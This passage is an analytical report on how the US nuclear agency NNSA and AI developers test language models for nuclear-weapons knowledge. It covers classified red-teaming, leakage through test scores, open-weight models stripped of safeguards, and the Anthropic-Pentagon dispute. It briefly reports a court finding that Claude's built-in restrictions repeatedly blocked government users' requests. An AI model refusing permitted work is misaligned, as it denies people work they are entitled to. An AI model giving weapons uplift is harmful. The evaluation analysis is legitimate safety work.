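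The second route goes through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Biden administration called the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the centre in August 2024. In May 2026 the agency announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI for tests before release, then took the announcement down without explanation, CIO Dive reports. The removal alone doesn't show that the agreements ended.

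An agreement with the centre does not mean that a developer's models have been tested for nuclear knowledge. Under the 2024 memorandum, the centre had to test for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, and for harmful autonomous behaviour. It could add other risks, but nuclear weapons were not on the list because the White House had assigned that testing to NNSA. The two bodies were supposed to work closely together, and NNSA had to share its results with the centre within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. The centre was the government's main contact for telling a developer that its model was dangerous. NNSA might therefore also test a model whose developer had signed only with Commerce, but the public can't tell from the agreement whether it did.

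The time available may also be too short. Under the June 2026 order, the government can request at most 30 days with a model before release. If a developer granted all 30 days, moving the model onto a classified system took 10 of them, and NNSA then used the full 30 days that the memorandum allowed for an evaluation, NNSA would finish 10 days after the model's public release. The developer could wait for the result but would not have to.

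NNSA can avoid these negotiations by downloading an open-weight model. It can copy the files onto a classified computer, remove the safeguards and train the model further without telling the developer. This works for foreign developers too, including those that would never sign an agreement with a US nuclear weapons agency. The tests also match the threat well, because a hostile state can do the same things to the same files.

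The government can do very little about a bad result from an open-weight model. If NNSA found that a proprietary model gave dangerous help, the developer could add a filter that would apply to every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model could publish a safer version, but people who had the old one could keep it, and anyone could strip the safeguards from the new one. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to join the programme before releasing a covered open-weight model, the only point at which a test could prevent the harm. The bill could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

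Late results can still show the people who guard nuclear material what an attacker may already have. They also provide a baseline for judging proprietary models, because a filter on a proprietary model protects less if a free model already gives the same help.

### The 2026 dispute with Anthropic

On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic, which had a contract with the Pentagon, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally keeps for foreign adversaries (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*).

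In their talks, the two sides argued over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, according to a Washington Post account cited in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). The dispute was not about whether Claude revealed nuclear secrets.

The order covered the Department of Energy as well as the Pentagon. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in March that the Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, Claude was available across the Livermore laboratory, which has nearly 10,000 employees, and at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory. The agency that buys technology for the rest of the government had already ended its deal with Anthropic.

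The phrase "all existing contracts and uses" is broad enough to include NNSA's tests of Claude, though testing a model may not count as using it. Most agencies used Claude to get work done, whereas NNSA was checking it for dangers, and a government that distrusts a company has more reason to check its products. But testers have to run a model to test it, and they need the developer's cooperation to get each new version. Salem named NNSA's 2025 work with Anthropic on a classifier for nuclear conversations when describing what the feud might affect.

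Reports also differ on how much time the Department had. O'Brien and Toropin wrote that most agencies had to stop immediately and that only the Pentagon got six months. Salem described the six months as a phase-out for agencies in general.

Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether the tests of Claude stopped, continued or resumed after the order. In March, the Department's AI page did not name any developers. If the tests did stop, Anthropic could keep running its classifier, but it would have no official assessment of its newer models' nuclear knowledge. NNSA would have lost its ability to assess a leading developer's models, and it could not download them to test instead, because Claude's weights are not public.

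The government's relations with Anthropic remained unstable. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House led a thaw after the Pentagon dispute, but in June 2026 the administration forced Anthropic to disable its newest models. Anthropic said the government had cited unspecified national security concerns, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. This showed that the government can get a proprietary model switched off for everyone, which it could never do with an open-weight model.

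On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's label of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. The majority rejected Anthropic's arguments that the label was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond what the law allowed. They found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, and not to punish the company for supporting AI regulation.

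The ruling concerns Claude's use in the Pentagon's own information systems and does not decide whether NNSA may test the model. Anthropic had won a parallel case in August and was considering a further appeal in this one. The court counted it against Claude that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, but NNSA's tests are partly meant to help Anthropic make Claude refuse dangerous nuclear requests. A developer that wants to satisfy both the Pentagon and NNSA may need to give the military a version with fewer restrictions than the public one, and NNSA would then have two versions to test.

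The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would only partly prevent another break of this kind. It would oblige developers to cooperate, but the break in February 2026 came when the government withdrew. The bill's requirement that the Secretary of Energy run a testing programme would probably help more, because a president can't cancel a statutory requirement by order.

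## How a classified test is run and what the company is told

After a developer agrees to a test, NNSA has to put the model on a classified computer, question it, judge the answers and report back. Only the work with Anthropic has enough public detail to trace these steps, and most of that detail comes from the company. NNSA told Axios in November 2024 why the tests mattered but gave no details of how it ran them.

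### How the tests of Claude began

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 dates the company's "formal partnership" with NNSA to February 2024. In a February 2025 post, Anthropic dates the first evaluation in a Top Secret environment to April 2024, and Axios also reports that red-teaming began that month.

Most likely, the two sides reached an agreement in February and NNSA started questioning the model in April. No source states this explicitly, and Anthropic makes the timing less clear in its August 2025 announcement of a classifier for nuclear conversations, where it writes that the two "partnered" "last April". That must also mean April 2024, because the announcement describes a full year of testing before work on safeguards began.

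If this is right, the agreement came before Anthropic publicly released Claude 3 Sonnet, the first model NNSA tested, in March 2024. Neither side has described what happened between February and April, but installing a model on a Top Secret system and arranging access for the right people could easily take two months.

Axios described the work as a pilot programme that would run through February 2025, which gave NNSA time to also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Testers could ask both Anthropic models the same questions to see whether the newer one gave more dangerous help. It is not known whether NNSA did this.

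The testing seems to have continued after the pilot. A year of red-teaming from April 2024 would have ended around April 2025, two months after the planned finish. Anthropic's Marina Favaro later said that NNSA had tested successive Claude models, and in February 2026 the company still described the partnership as current. But there is no public list of the models tested after Claude 3.5 Sonnet or of the test dates. In the latest official statement, from March 2026, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Department was reviewing its uses of Anthropic's technology.

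The sources also differ slightly on who did the testing. Anthropic's classifier announcement says NNSA staff did the red-teaming, while its February 2025 post says the company worked with both NNSA and the national laboratories. Laboratory experts therefore took part in some way, but they may have written questions, typed them in, judged the answers or only given advice.

According to the February 2025 post, the first evaluation was meant to find out how language models might add to nuclear security risks or "help to address" them. Some of the early sessions may therefore have explored whether Claude could be useful to NNSA's specialists.

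### Inside the Top Secret environment

Anthropic could move quickly in 2024 because its partner Amazon already had computers for classified work. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a 2013 partnership with the US intelligence agencies led Amazon to build secure computing for classified and Top Secret data over the following years. Amazon invested billions of dollars in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. Axios reported that Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic told Axios it believed no frontier model had been used in a Top Secret environment before.

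The first tests probably ran on Amazon's Top Secret cloud. Favaro later said that NNSA tests Claude in the agency's own secure cloud. Both descriptions could fit the same system, since an agency can have its own closed area on computers that Amazon built, but NNSA may also have moved the tests at some point.

When a member of the public uses Claude, the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls or rents, and the company can keep a record of the questions and answers. In a classified test, a copy of the model goes to the government, and the questions and answers stay there. Anthropic also takes a risk, because anyone who stole the copy could run the model without the company's knowledge.

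Most of what a scientist would want to know about the tests is not public:

| Feature of the test | What is public | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | Nothing | A short test can miss a rare dangerous answer |
| Scoring | NNSA produces "high-level metrics" of some kind | A score could measure accuracy, danger or uplift |
| Safeguards | Nothing about NNSA's tests | A model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge |
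| Search tools | Nothing about NNSA's tests | A model without search may do worse than the public version |
| Results | Anthropic does not publish them | Outsiders cannot tell whether any model gave dangerous help |

A test with too few questions can easily miss dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in every 200 questions of a certain kind. A tester who asks 100 of these questions has a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous answers (0.995 to the power of 100). A language model's answers to the same question also vary at random, so testers may need to ask it many times before they can rely on the result.

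Anthropic describes the conditions of its own weapons tests, which are mostly about biology. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, it tests several versions of a model, including "helpful-only" ones with the safeguards removed. It gives them search and research tools for knowledge questions, refines its prompts after failures, and reports the highest score any version achieves. The aim is to estimate the most the model could do. NNSA would have good reason to do the same, but the card does not say that it does.

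Web search would be especially hard to reproduce because a Top Secret system has to stay cut off from the public internet. NNSA could instead load a large collection of documents for the model to search. If it didn't, its tests would measure what Claude can answer without search and could underestimate what a user could learn from a version that can browse the web.

### Why the model has to go to the secrets

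Typing questions into the public version of Claude would be much cheaper for NNSA's experts. In February 2025, scientists at several national laboratories were due to try Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their own research problems at an event called the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam, and Anthropic planned to use their feedback to improve the model. A chemist with an unclassified problem can show Anthropic the question, the model's answer and any mistake in it.

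A weapons designer usually can't show the company the questions, the model's answers or the grades. A question may be secret because it reveals which problem the designer considers important or which detail determines success or failure. An answer may be secret if it contains true information that the government protects. A grade may be secret even when the answer came from a public website, because it confirms that the website is right.

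The Department of Energy's classification rules require people to protect material that may contain Restricted Data at the highest classification level it might have, until a trained reviewer has examined it. A test could generate thousands of pages of such material. The testers may hold these pages as "working papers", marked with the date and potential level. A reviewer must examine any that contain Restricted Data before they leave the group that produced them, or once someone has kept them for more than 180 days.

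Under the same rules, two unclassified facts may also form a classified statement if they are combined in a specific way. A large collection of unclassified items can be classified too, because of how the items were selected or arranged or how complete the collection is. A list of 300 test questions could fall under this rule even if each question came from a textbook, because the full list might show what NNSA worries about most. Reviewers may not label such a collection paragraph by paragraph, so nobody could pull out the parts marked unclassified and send them to Anthropic.

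If a model's answer is new, the reviewer might find no guidance that covers it. The question goes to the Department's Director of Classification, who has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance already classifies the information. If it doesn't, the Director must make a new decision and report it within 90 days of receiving the material. In the meantime, the answer counts as at least Secret Restricted Data. Anthropic published its system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 about two and a half months apart, so a ruling on one model's answer could arrive after the next model was released.

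Anthropic cannot keep its usual logs of a classified test. Engineers normally investigate a bad answer by rereading the conversation and running it again with small changes to find the cause. In a classified test, only people on the government's side, who did not build the model, can do this.

The rules offer a partial remedy. Officials should move the classified parts of a document into a separate addendum when as much information as possible needs to be public, or when this would make the document easier to handle. NNSA could write a report on a model with an unclassified main text and a classified addendum. The main text would be less useful if much of the evidence had to go into the addendum.

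### The 2026 cloud for Secret Restricted Data

In June 2026, after those first tests, NNSA announced the first cloud with an "enterprise authorization" to process Secret Restricted Data. It is meant to connect the agency's laboratories, plants and other sites so that they can use the same tools.

NNSA listed product development, digital engineering, simulation and data analysis as uses for the cloud. The cloud will also host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. NNSA did not list testing commercial models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, and there is no public evidence that it runs such tests there.

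A permanent installation could be a good place for these tests. Designers at Los Alamos and Livermore and engineers at Sandia could question the same copy of a model and compare their judgements without carrying disks between sites. NNSA could store its questions and marks next to the model, then rerun the whole set whenever a developer supplied a new version. That would bring the testing closer to the quick, automated tests that the 2024 national security memorandum asked for. It might also reduce the setup time for each model.

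The new cloud handles information only up to the Secret level, so tests that draw on Top Secret intelligence about a particular group or country would have to stay elsewhere. Moving a test from Top Secret to Secret would not bring in many more experts, because the Department's higher clearance, Q, covers both Secret and Top Secret Restricted Data, and people at both levels still have to show a need to know.

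Faster computers would not change what NNSA may tell a developer. They could even make this restriction more obvious, because NNSA would gather far more detailed results that it could not pass on.

### The rule against confirming secrets

The Department's "no comment" policy bans confirming published secrets. It covers whether a claim is classified as well as whether it is technically accurate, so a cleared physicist may not tell an outsider that a weapons claim on a website is classified.

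An earlier version of the policy, the Code of Federal Regulations' *No comment policy* (2013), banned authorised holders from confirming or expanding on classified information in the public domain. The current version also covers information that is only suspected of being classified, so an expert doesn't have to check whether a claim is classified before declining to comment on it.

Neither version uses the word "deny", but selective denials would reveal secrets. Suppose a journalist shows an official ten claims about a secret subject, nine of them false. If the official denies the nine and refuses to comment on the tenth, the journalist knows which one is true. Officials therefore have to stay silent about false claims to protect true ones, which is why government agencies so often "neither confirm nor deny" a claim.

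It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer counts as "open literature", and an answer Claude gives inside a Top Secret system has not been published. But Anthropic's staff can ask the public version of Claude the same question. If they get the same answer and know that NNSA marked it correct, an uncleared company has received confirmed weapons information. The law restricts who may have such information, whether or not the no-comment rule applies to the chatbot. A list of only the model's mistakes would be no safer, because any question missing from the list would be one the model got right.

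This rule could lapse in July 2031. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a regulation that would add an expiry date to many of its rules, including the whole part on nuclear classification. The regulation was due to take effect on July 13, 2026, unless significant objections led the Department to withdraw it. The Department could renew the classification rules repeatedly, for up to five years at a time. Many of the other rules got only one year, but the Department judged that those protecting its information, staff and materials deserved longer. Even if the classification rules lapsed, Restricted Data would remain secret, because the Atomic Energy Act defines it.

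### How much a test score can give away

Information theory provides a measure of how much a test report could reveal. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a report can take N different forms, it carries at most log₂ N bits.

Suppose NNSA asks a model 100 questions and marks each answer right or wrong. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of marks, so the full list of marks can carry up to 100 bits of information. If NNSA tells the company only the number of correct answers, there are 101 possible totals, from 0 to 100, which carry at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. A grade of low, medium or high carries at most about 1.6 bits.

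These are upper limits. If the company could already predict each mark with 90% confidence, it would learn only about 0.47 bits per mark on average, and about 47 bits from the full list. It also learns less than the maximum from the total if some totals are much more likely than others. If every mark were as unpredictable as a coin toss, most totals would fall near 50, and the company would learn about 4.4 bits from the exact number.

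A few bits of information can be enough to find a secret. Suppose the secret is a whole number from 1 to 1,024. The question "Is it above 512?" eliminates half the candidates, whatever the answer. Each further yes-or-no question can halve the remaining candidates, so ten questions are enough to find the number, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A developer who could choose the test questions and see the marks could, in principle, narrow down a real secret in the same way.

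An ordinary test reveals a secret much less efficiently. If the model guesses a number and NNSA marks it wrong, that rules out only one of the 1,024 candidates. On average, a mark on such a guess carries about 0.01 bits. But if the guess is right, marking it "correct" reveals the whole secret. A cautious official can't rely on the low average, because the damage comes from the rare case. The number of bits also doesn't measure how harmful they are. Fifty bits about a textbook exercise wouldn't help a weapons programme, but one bit showing which of two approaches works could save it years.

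Totals can also reveal individual marks. A score of 100 out of 100 reveals every mark, and comparing two totals can reveal a single one. Suppose that NNSA reports 63 correct answers out of 100, then drops a question and reports 62 out of 99. Anyone who knows which question NNSA dropped can tell that the model answered it correctly. NNSA would therefore have to consider each new report together with all the earlier ones.

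These examples all assume that the company knows the questions. If NNSA keeps the questions secret, a list of marks reveals nothing directly about nuclear weapons, because nobody outside can match a mark to a fact. But the marks are then almost useless to the company's engineers, who need to know what the model got wrong to fix it.

Giving a company only a total score and keeping the questions secret is the safest of these options for a private report, but publishing that score could still do harm. If NNSA announced that a particular model had answered 95% of its weapons questions correctly, people with bad intentions would know which model to use and how far to trust it. A published score would be a much clearer signal than the facial expressions that Livermore took care to hide in the Nth Country Experiment, and anyone could see it.

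### What Anthropic receives and publishes

The two system cards each have one paragraph on nuclear risk, and the paragraphs are almost identical. In both, Anthropic writes that it runs no internal evaluations for nuclear and radiological risk and that NNSA evaluates its models instead. Anthropic does not publish the results. To protect sensitive information, NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" with the company, which uses them to develop safeguards with the agency.

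The Opus 4.6 card covers biological risks in far more detail than nuclear ones. For example, Anthropic gives a score of 0.79 on a long task involving influenza, just below 0.8, the score at which it considers that a model may have crossed its threshold. It also reports that people with access to the model did about twice as well in one biology trial as people without it. Readers can dispute the threshold or the trial because the card describes them, but the nuclear paragraph reports no results.

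Nobody has explained what the "high-level metrics" are. They could be the share of answers that NNSA found concerning, a rating for each broad subject, or a statement that one model is more dangerous than another. "Guidance" could be advice to make the model more careful about certain topics. Anthropic has described two specific things it received from NNSA for its work on the classifier: the list of nuclear risk indicators, and example prompts from which the company generated hundreds of test cases.

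In 2024, Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. Its August 2025 promise to other developers covered only its approach to the classifier, not its findings about Claude.

### What a developer can decide with so little

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide which safeguards a model needs before release. For Opus 4.6, they received a report from teams working on biology, cyberattacks and AI's ability to speed up its own development, along with a critique by a separate internal team. The model's system card mentions no equivalent nuclear team. Anthropic relies on partners for its nuclear assessments, but it doesn't explain how it uses NNSA's metrics in the decision or whether it receives them before release.

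Under Anthropic's defined thresholds, a model needs stronger protections if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic measures this help against the tools available in 2023. A higher threshold covers models that could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both have the stronger protections, and Anthropic judged that neither had reached the higher threshold.

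The published reasons for that judgement are almost entirely about biology. Even in biology, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.5 card that restrictions on information had left it with a "limited understanding of the threat actors" and of how a model's abilities translate into real risks. The problem is probably worse for nuclear weapons. To apply its threshold, the company needs to know how much a model helps a certain kind of user compared with the tools of 2023. It couldn't learn that from a rate of correct answers, but it could from NNSA's guidance if the agency's experts had made the comparison themselves.

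Anthropic can still make some important decisions from high-level feedback, without knowing any classified details. If NNSA warned that a model was much more dangerous than the previous one, the company could delay the release, block a whole subject, or watch nuclear conversations more closely. It could also track a metric from one model to the next, as long as NNSA kept the questions and the marking the same.

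Repairing a specific weakness is much harder. Suppose that NNSA finds 12 concerning answers to 200 questions, Anthropic changes the model, and NNSA then finds 9. The change may have fixed three answers and left the other nine, or it may have fixed all 12 and created nine new problems. An engineer would keep the change in the first case and look for side effects in the second, but the totals are the same in both. With numbers this small, the drop from 12 to 9 could also be due to chance.

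Anthropic can't rerun the test to check the results, because it doesn't have the questions. It also can't check whether NNSA's experts marked an answer too harshly, or whether a low score means the model lacked the knowledge or refused to share it. A cleared employee could in principle look at the details, but could not explain them to the uncleared colleagues who train the model.

The company therefore has to choose broad measures and ask NNSA whether they worked. It runs no nuclear evaluations of its own, so if NNSA stopped testing, the people who decide on a release would have to rely on the agency's findings about older models or on tests that uncleared staff could design and grade.

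## What only cleared experts can measure

Anthropic leaves nuclear testing to NNSA and says nuclear risk is hard for "a private company acting alone" to evaluate. OpenAI, Google and Amazon have still tested their own models, using outside specialists and unclassified questions. How much they can learn this way depends on which questions require classified information to answer.

| Question about the model | Who can answer it | Why |
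|---|---|---|
| How much general nuclear science does it know? | Outsiders | The answers are in textbooks |
| Does it refuse dangerous requests? | Outsiders | Anyone can recognise a refusal |
| Can it plan a long technical task? | Outsiders | A harmless task can stand in for the real one |
| How much does it help people use public material? | Outsiders | They can compare people who have the model with people who don't |
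| Does a specific answer match a secret fact? | Cleared experts | Only they know the fact |
| Would a wrong answer mislead the user or help? | Cleared experts | They know how close it is to the truth and how soon the user would notice the error |
| Do harmless public facts combine into something sensitive? | Cleared experts | They know what the finished picture looks like |
| Which missing step matters most? | Cleared experts | They know which steps are hard in practice |

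Some measurements only partly require cleared experts. An outsider can count a model's refusals, for example, but may not know whether the model should also have refused a question that it answered. A clearance alone isn't enough to judge every answer, because cleared experts are allowed to see only the secrets that their own work requires.

### What an open test covers

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory but not one of the three weapons laboratories, published an early open test of nuclear knowledge in *Nuclear QA* (Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023). Subject experts wrote the 100 questions from scratch, and an NNSA research office that works against the spread of nuclear weapons supported the project. The questions include how many neutrons a uranium-238 atom contains (146) and why some reactors have "poison rods", which absorb neutrons. The questions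 are split about evenly among easy, medium and hard, and three quarters need only a short answer.

Even these questions were difficult to mark automatically. If the correct answer is "He", the symbol for helium, a program that compares letters would give half marks for "H", which is hydrogen. A specialist therefore graded every answer on a five-point scale, from 5 for correct to 1 for nonsense or an answer from another field.

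The best of the four models, Llama 2, got 27 answers fully right. Flan-T5 got only 13 right but had the highest average grade, because half of its answers were wrong but related to the question. Acharya and colleagues therefore ranked the models by the number of correct answers. All four were small models even for 2023, so we can infer little from their scores about a frontier model's nuclear knowledge today.

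Los Alamos has since published a much larger test, *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026), with about 1,240 true-or-false, numerical and verbal questions on nuclear engineering. Some came from experts or existing collections, and a language model helped write others from technical texts. The Pacific Northwest team had rejected machine-written questions as too low in quality, but acknowledged that a test with thousands of questions would need some automation.

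The laboratory can publish a test like this because its questions cover only open science. A model with a perfect score would know as much as a good nuclear engineer, and many countries without nuclear weapons employ thousands of such engineers.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that an attacker needs but that is not enough to cause harm. A model that fails them is therefore less likely to be dangerous, while a model that passes needs a harder test to determine whether it is.

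### Developers' own nuclear tests

OpenAI ran several harder tests on o1, a reasoning model it released in 2024. According to the *o1 system card* (2024), nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects held 42 conversations with a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse. They tried to get help with the steps of making a weapon and rated each conversation for risk. The final ratings were low for 32 conversations and medium for 10.

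Experts first rated four conversations high, but other experts reviewed them and lowered the ratings. Only conversations rated high or above went to a second reviewer. Reviewers could therefore correct a false alarm, but nobody checked a dangerous answer that the first expert had failed to recognise and rated low. This is a serious weakness in a test without classified information, because an expert who doesn't know the secret could easily make that mistake.

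OpenAI also gave o1 87 multiple-choice questions that required expert or tacit knowledge, and the version with safeguards scored 70%. A nuclear security fellow at MIT wrote both these questions and the company's 222 more general ones. An author without a clearance can cover a lot of the open literature but can't include questions whose answers are classified.

OpenAI rated o1 "low" overall for radiological and nuclear weapons, noting that the released version refused every prompt rated medium or high. The ten conversations rated medium are better evidence of the knowledge in the model itself.

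In 2025, OpenAI stopped using this scale for nuclear risk. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, which the company calls Tracked Categories and measures for each major release. Nuclear and radiological risk became a Research Category, which the company studies but which doesn't yet meet all its criteria for tracking. One criterion is that tests can closely track the potential for severe harm. OpenAI doesn't say which criteria nuclear risk fails to meet, but this one is a likely candidate. If a model did become able to help significantly, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government, given the difficulty of handling classified information.

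OpenAI's view had changed little by 2026. In its governance framework, the company noted that weapons work is secret and that the material and equipment needed to build a weapon are hard to get. In July, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced three models and rated them in the three Tracked Categories. Nuclear risk could not be rated this way because the framework has no threshold for it.

Google has relied on outside testers as well as its own staff. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), an external group asked the model single questions on every stage of a radiological or nuclear threat, then held longer conversations on the riskiest topics. The group found the answers accurate but not detailed enough to act on, and it did not measure uplift.

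Google compared Gemini 3 Pro's answers to what an attacker could find on the web. Its experts divided each scenario into stages and briefly summarized what the internet alone could provide at each stage. They found the nuclear answers generally accurate and, unlike those on the other three kinds of weapon, detailed enough to act on. But the answers contained little that was not already on the web. External testers rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four grades. They judged its answers too incomplete and too hard to act on to provide significant uplift.

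Google describes the two sets of findings as consistent. Both indicate that the uplift is small, but they seem to differ on whether someone could act on the nuclear answers. Experts who knew exactly what a weapon builder needs would be better able to settle this.

The finding "accurate but not new" is also partly a product of the method. An uncleared tester can easily confirm an answer that is already on the web. If an answer isn't there, the tester can try to check it by calculation, but often won't know whether it is an error or a secret. So most of the answers the tester can confidently call accurate won't be new, even if the model also produces some that are both accurate and new.

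The result also applies only to attackers with low to medium resources, because Google's threshold doesn't cover well-funded state programmes. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* still treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one domain.

Amazon has published the strongest evidence of uplift from unclassified tests. It hired Nemesys Insights, a specialist firm, to test its Nova models on radiological and nuclear subjects. According to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), the firm began with human red-teaming focused on how non-state groups might acquire or use illicit material. It then assessed the models' answers to set prompts and ran uplift studies.

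The firm's later study of Nova 2.0 Lite had nearly 800 participants. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of participants' plans for a radiological attack. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring. The study found the model below Amazon's risk threshold for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and for the four domains overall.

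Outsiders can therefore detect uplift, at least where most of the relevant knowledge is public. Krishna and colleagues don't give the size of the effect, so readers can't judge how worrying it was. The nuclear finding could mean either that the model gave little help or that the people who marked the plans could not recognise the help it gave. Amazon could not compare this finding with an automated score, because the automated tests it reports cover only biology and chemistry.

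### Plausible answers and correct answers

An invented example shows why a test may need both kinds of expert. A model answers 100 hard questions about a secret device. Uncleared physicists consider 60 of the answers plausible, while cleared graders, who know how the device works, find that 15 are correct. The two sets of marks could overlap as follows:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
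| Physicists find it plausible | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Physicists find it implausible | 3 | 37 | 40 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

If the developer had only the physicists' marks and treated every plausible answer as correct, it would count four times as many correct answers as the model gave. It would also miss three correct answers, perhaps because the device works in a way that seems unlikely from the open literature alone.

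Cleared graders working alone would report that 15% of the answers were correct, and might conclude that the model would nearly always mislead its users. But a user with some training in physics would reject the 37 wrong answers that look wrong, and would probably ignore the three correct answers that look implausible, which the graders would count as dangerous. Of the 60 answers that this user would take seriously, 12 are correct, or 20%.

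The 48 plausible but wrong answers still need sorting. Some would send a team in the wrong direction for months. Others might describe the right approach with one wrong number, which the team's first calculation would expose. If 10 of the 48 were of the second kind, 22 of the 60 plausible answers would help the user, not 12. Physicists who don't know the right approach can't tell which 10.

NNSA could combine the two sets of marks only on the classified side, because it can receive the physicists' ratings but can't send back a table that identifies the correct answers.

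Cleared experts are also needed to judge which gaps in a model's help are important. Suppose a team must complete all ten steps of a hypothetical task. It has a 90% chance of completing each of nine steps and a 5% chance of completing the tenth, so its overall chance is about 1.9%. A model that made one of the easier steps certain would raise this to 2.2%, while a model that raised the chance on the hard step to 50% would raise it to 19%. In both cases, an outsider who doesn't know which step is hard would see only that the model helps with one step out of ten.

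### United States v. Progressive

People without clearances can also assemble a secret from public facts. The best-known case began in early 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The article's writer, Howard Morland, was a freelance journalist and former Air Force pilot with little scientific training and no clearance. He read public sources, visited weapons plants and interviewed people who knew the subject, then looked for an explanation that fit everything he had learned.

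The magazine sent the Department of Energy a draft to check for technical accuracy. The Department replied that the article contained Restricted Data, and the government went to court to stop publication. The magazine argued that the information was already public. The government answered that some of it was not, and that the article as a whole could be secret even if Morland had used public sources.

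In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the disputed parts while the case continued. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", meaning that its weapons designers could learn which ideas not to waste time on.

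The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether it may ban an article of this kind. The magazine published the article that autumn.

An uncleared physicist could have checked each of Morland's sources and found them all harmless, but only someone who knew the secret could say whether his conclusion was close to it. The lawsuit also publicly suggested that he was close, which is the kind of confirmation that cleared experts are supposed to avoid.

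Morland's case doesn't show that a language model can do what he did, even though a model can process far more text and compare sources from many fields. Besides reading, Morland learned from interviews and visits, and he had to decide which of many possible explanations to believe. A model that produced 50 explanations, one of them correct, would be much less useful to a weapon builder than Morland's single article, unless it could also identify the correct one.

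### Whether a model can reveal a secret it never read

According to the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a model never trained on nuclear secrets has none to reveal. This applies to NNSA's tests too, because such a model will pass however good or bad the testers' prompts are. NNSA might then take credit for showing that the model is safe, even though it never had any secrets to reveal.

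A pass alone proves little, because the model may know nothing dangerous, the prompts may be poor, or the model may have refused to share what it knows. A model could use public text to work out a secret it has never read, if it is good enough at combining sources or at inference and calculation. Morland hadn't read the secret he described, and reached it largely by combining sources. The physicists in Livermore's Nth Country Experiment relied more on inference and calculation to work out a credible bomb design from open science.

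Khlaaf could reply that these were people, who could check their guesses against physics and experience, and that a model would mostly produce convincing nonsense. That may be true of a particular model, but someone has to test it to find out. NNSA's aim is broad enough to include secrets that a model works out for itself. The agency's Wendin Smith told Axios that the concern was AI's "ability to generate outputs" that could pose nuclear or radiological risks.

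NNSA could also test whether its prompts can draw out secrets that a model has learned. On a classified computer, testers could train a copy of an open-weight model on a few secret documents and then question it with their usual prompts. If the copy didn't reveal the secrets, the prompts would be too weak, and a pass by an ordinary model would mean little. If the copy did reveal them and an ordinary model still passed, that would be some evidence for Khlaaf's view that ordinary models have little to reveal.

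That check would cover only secrets the model had read. To test whether a model can work out a secret by combining public information, the testers could choose a secret that cleared experts know can be worked out from certain public documents, give the model those documents, and see whether the prompts lead it to the answer. NNSA has not said publicly whether it uses either check.

### How much a clean result proves

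Even with good prompts and cleared graders, a test can only put an upper limit on how often a model reveals a secret. If testers try *n* independent prompts and see no revealing answers, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three. For 300 prompts, the limit is about 1%.

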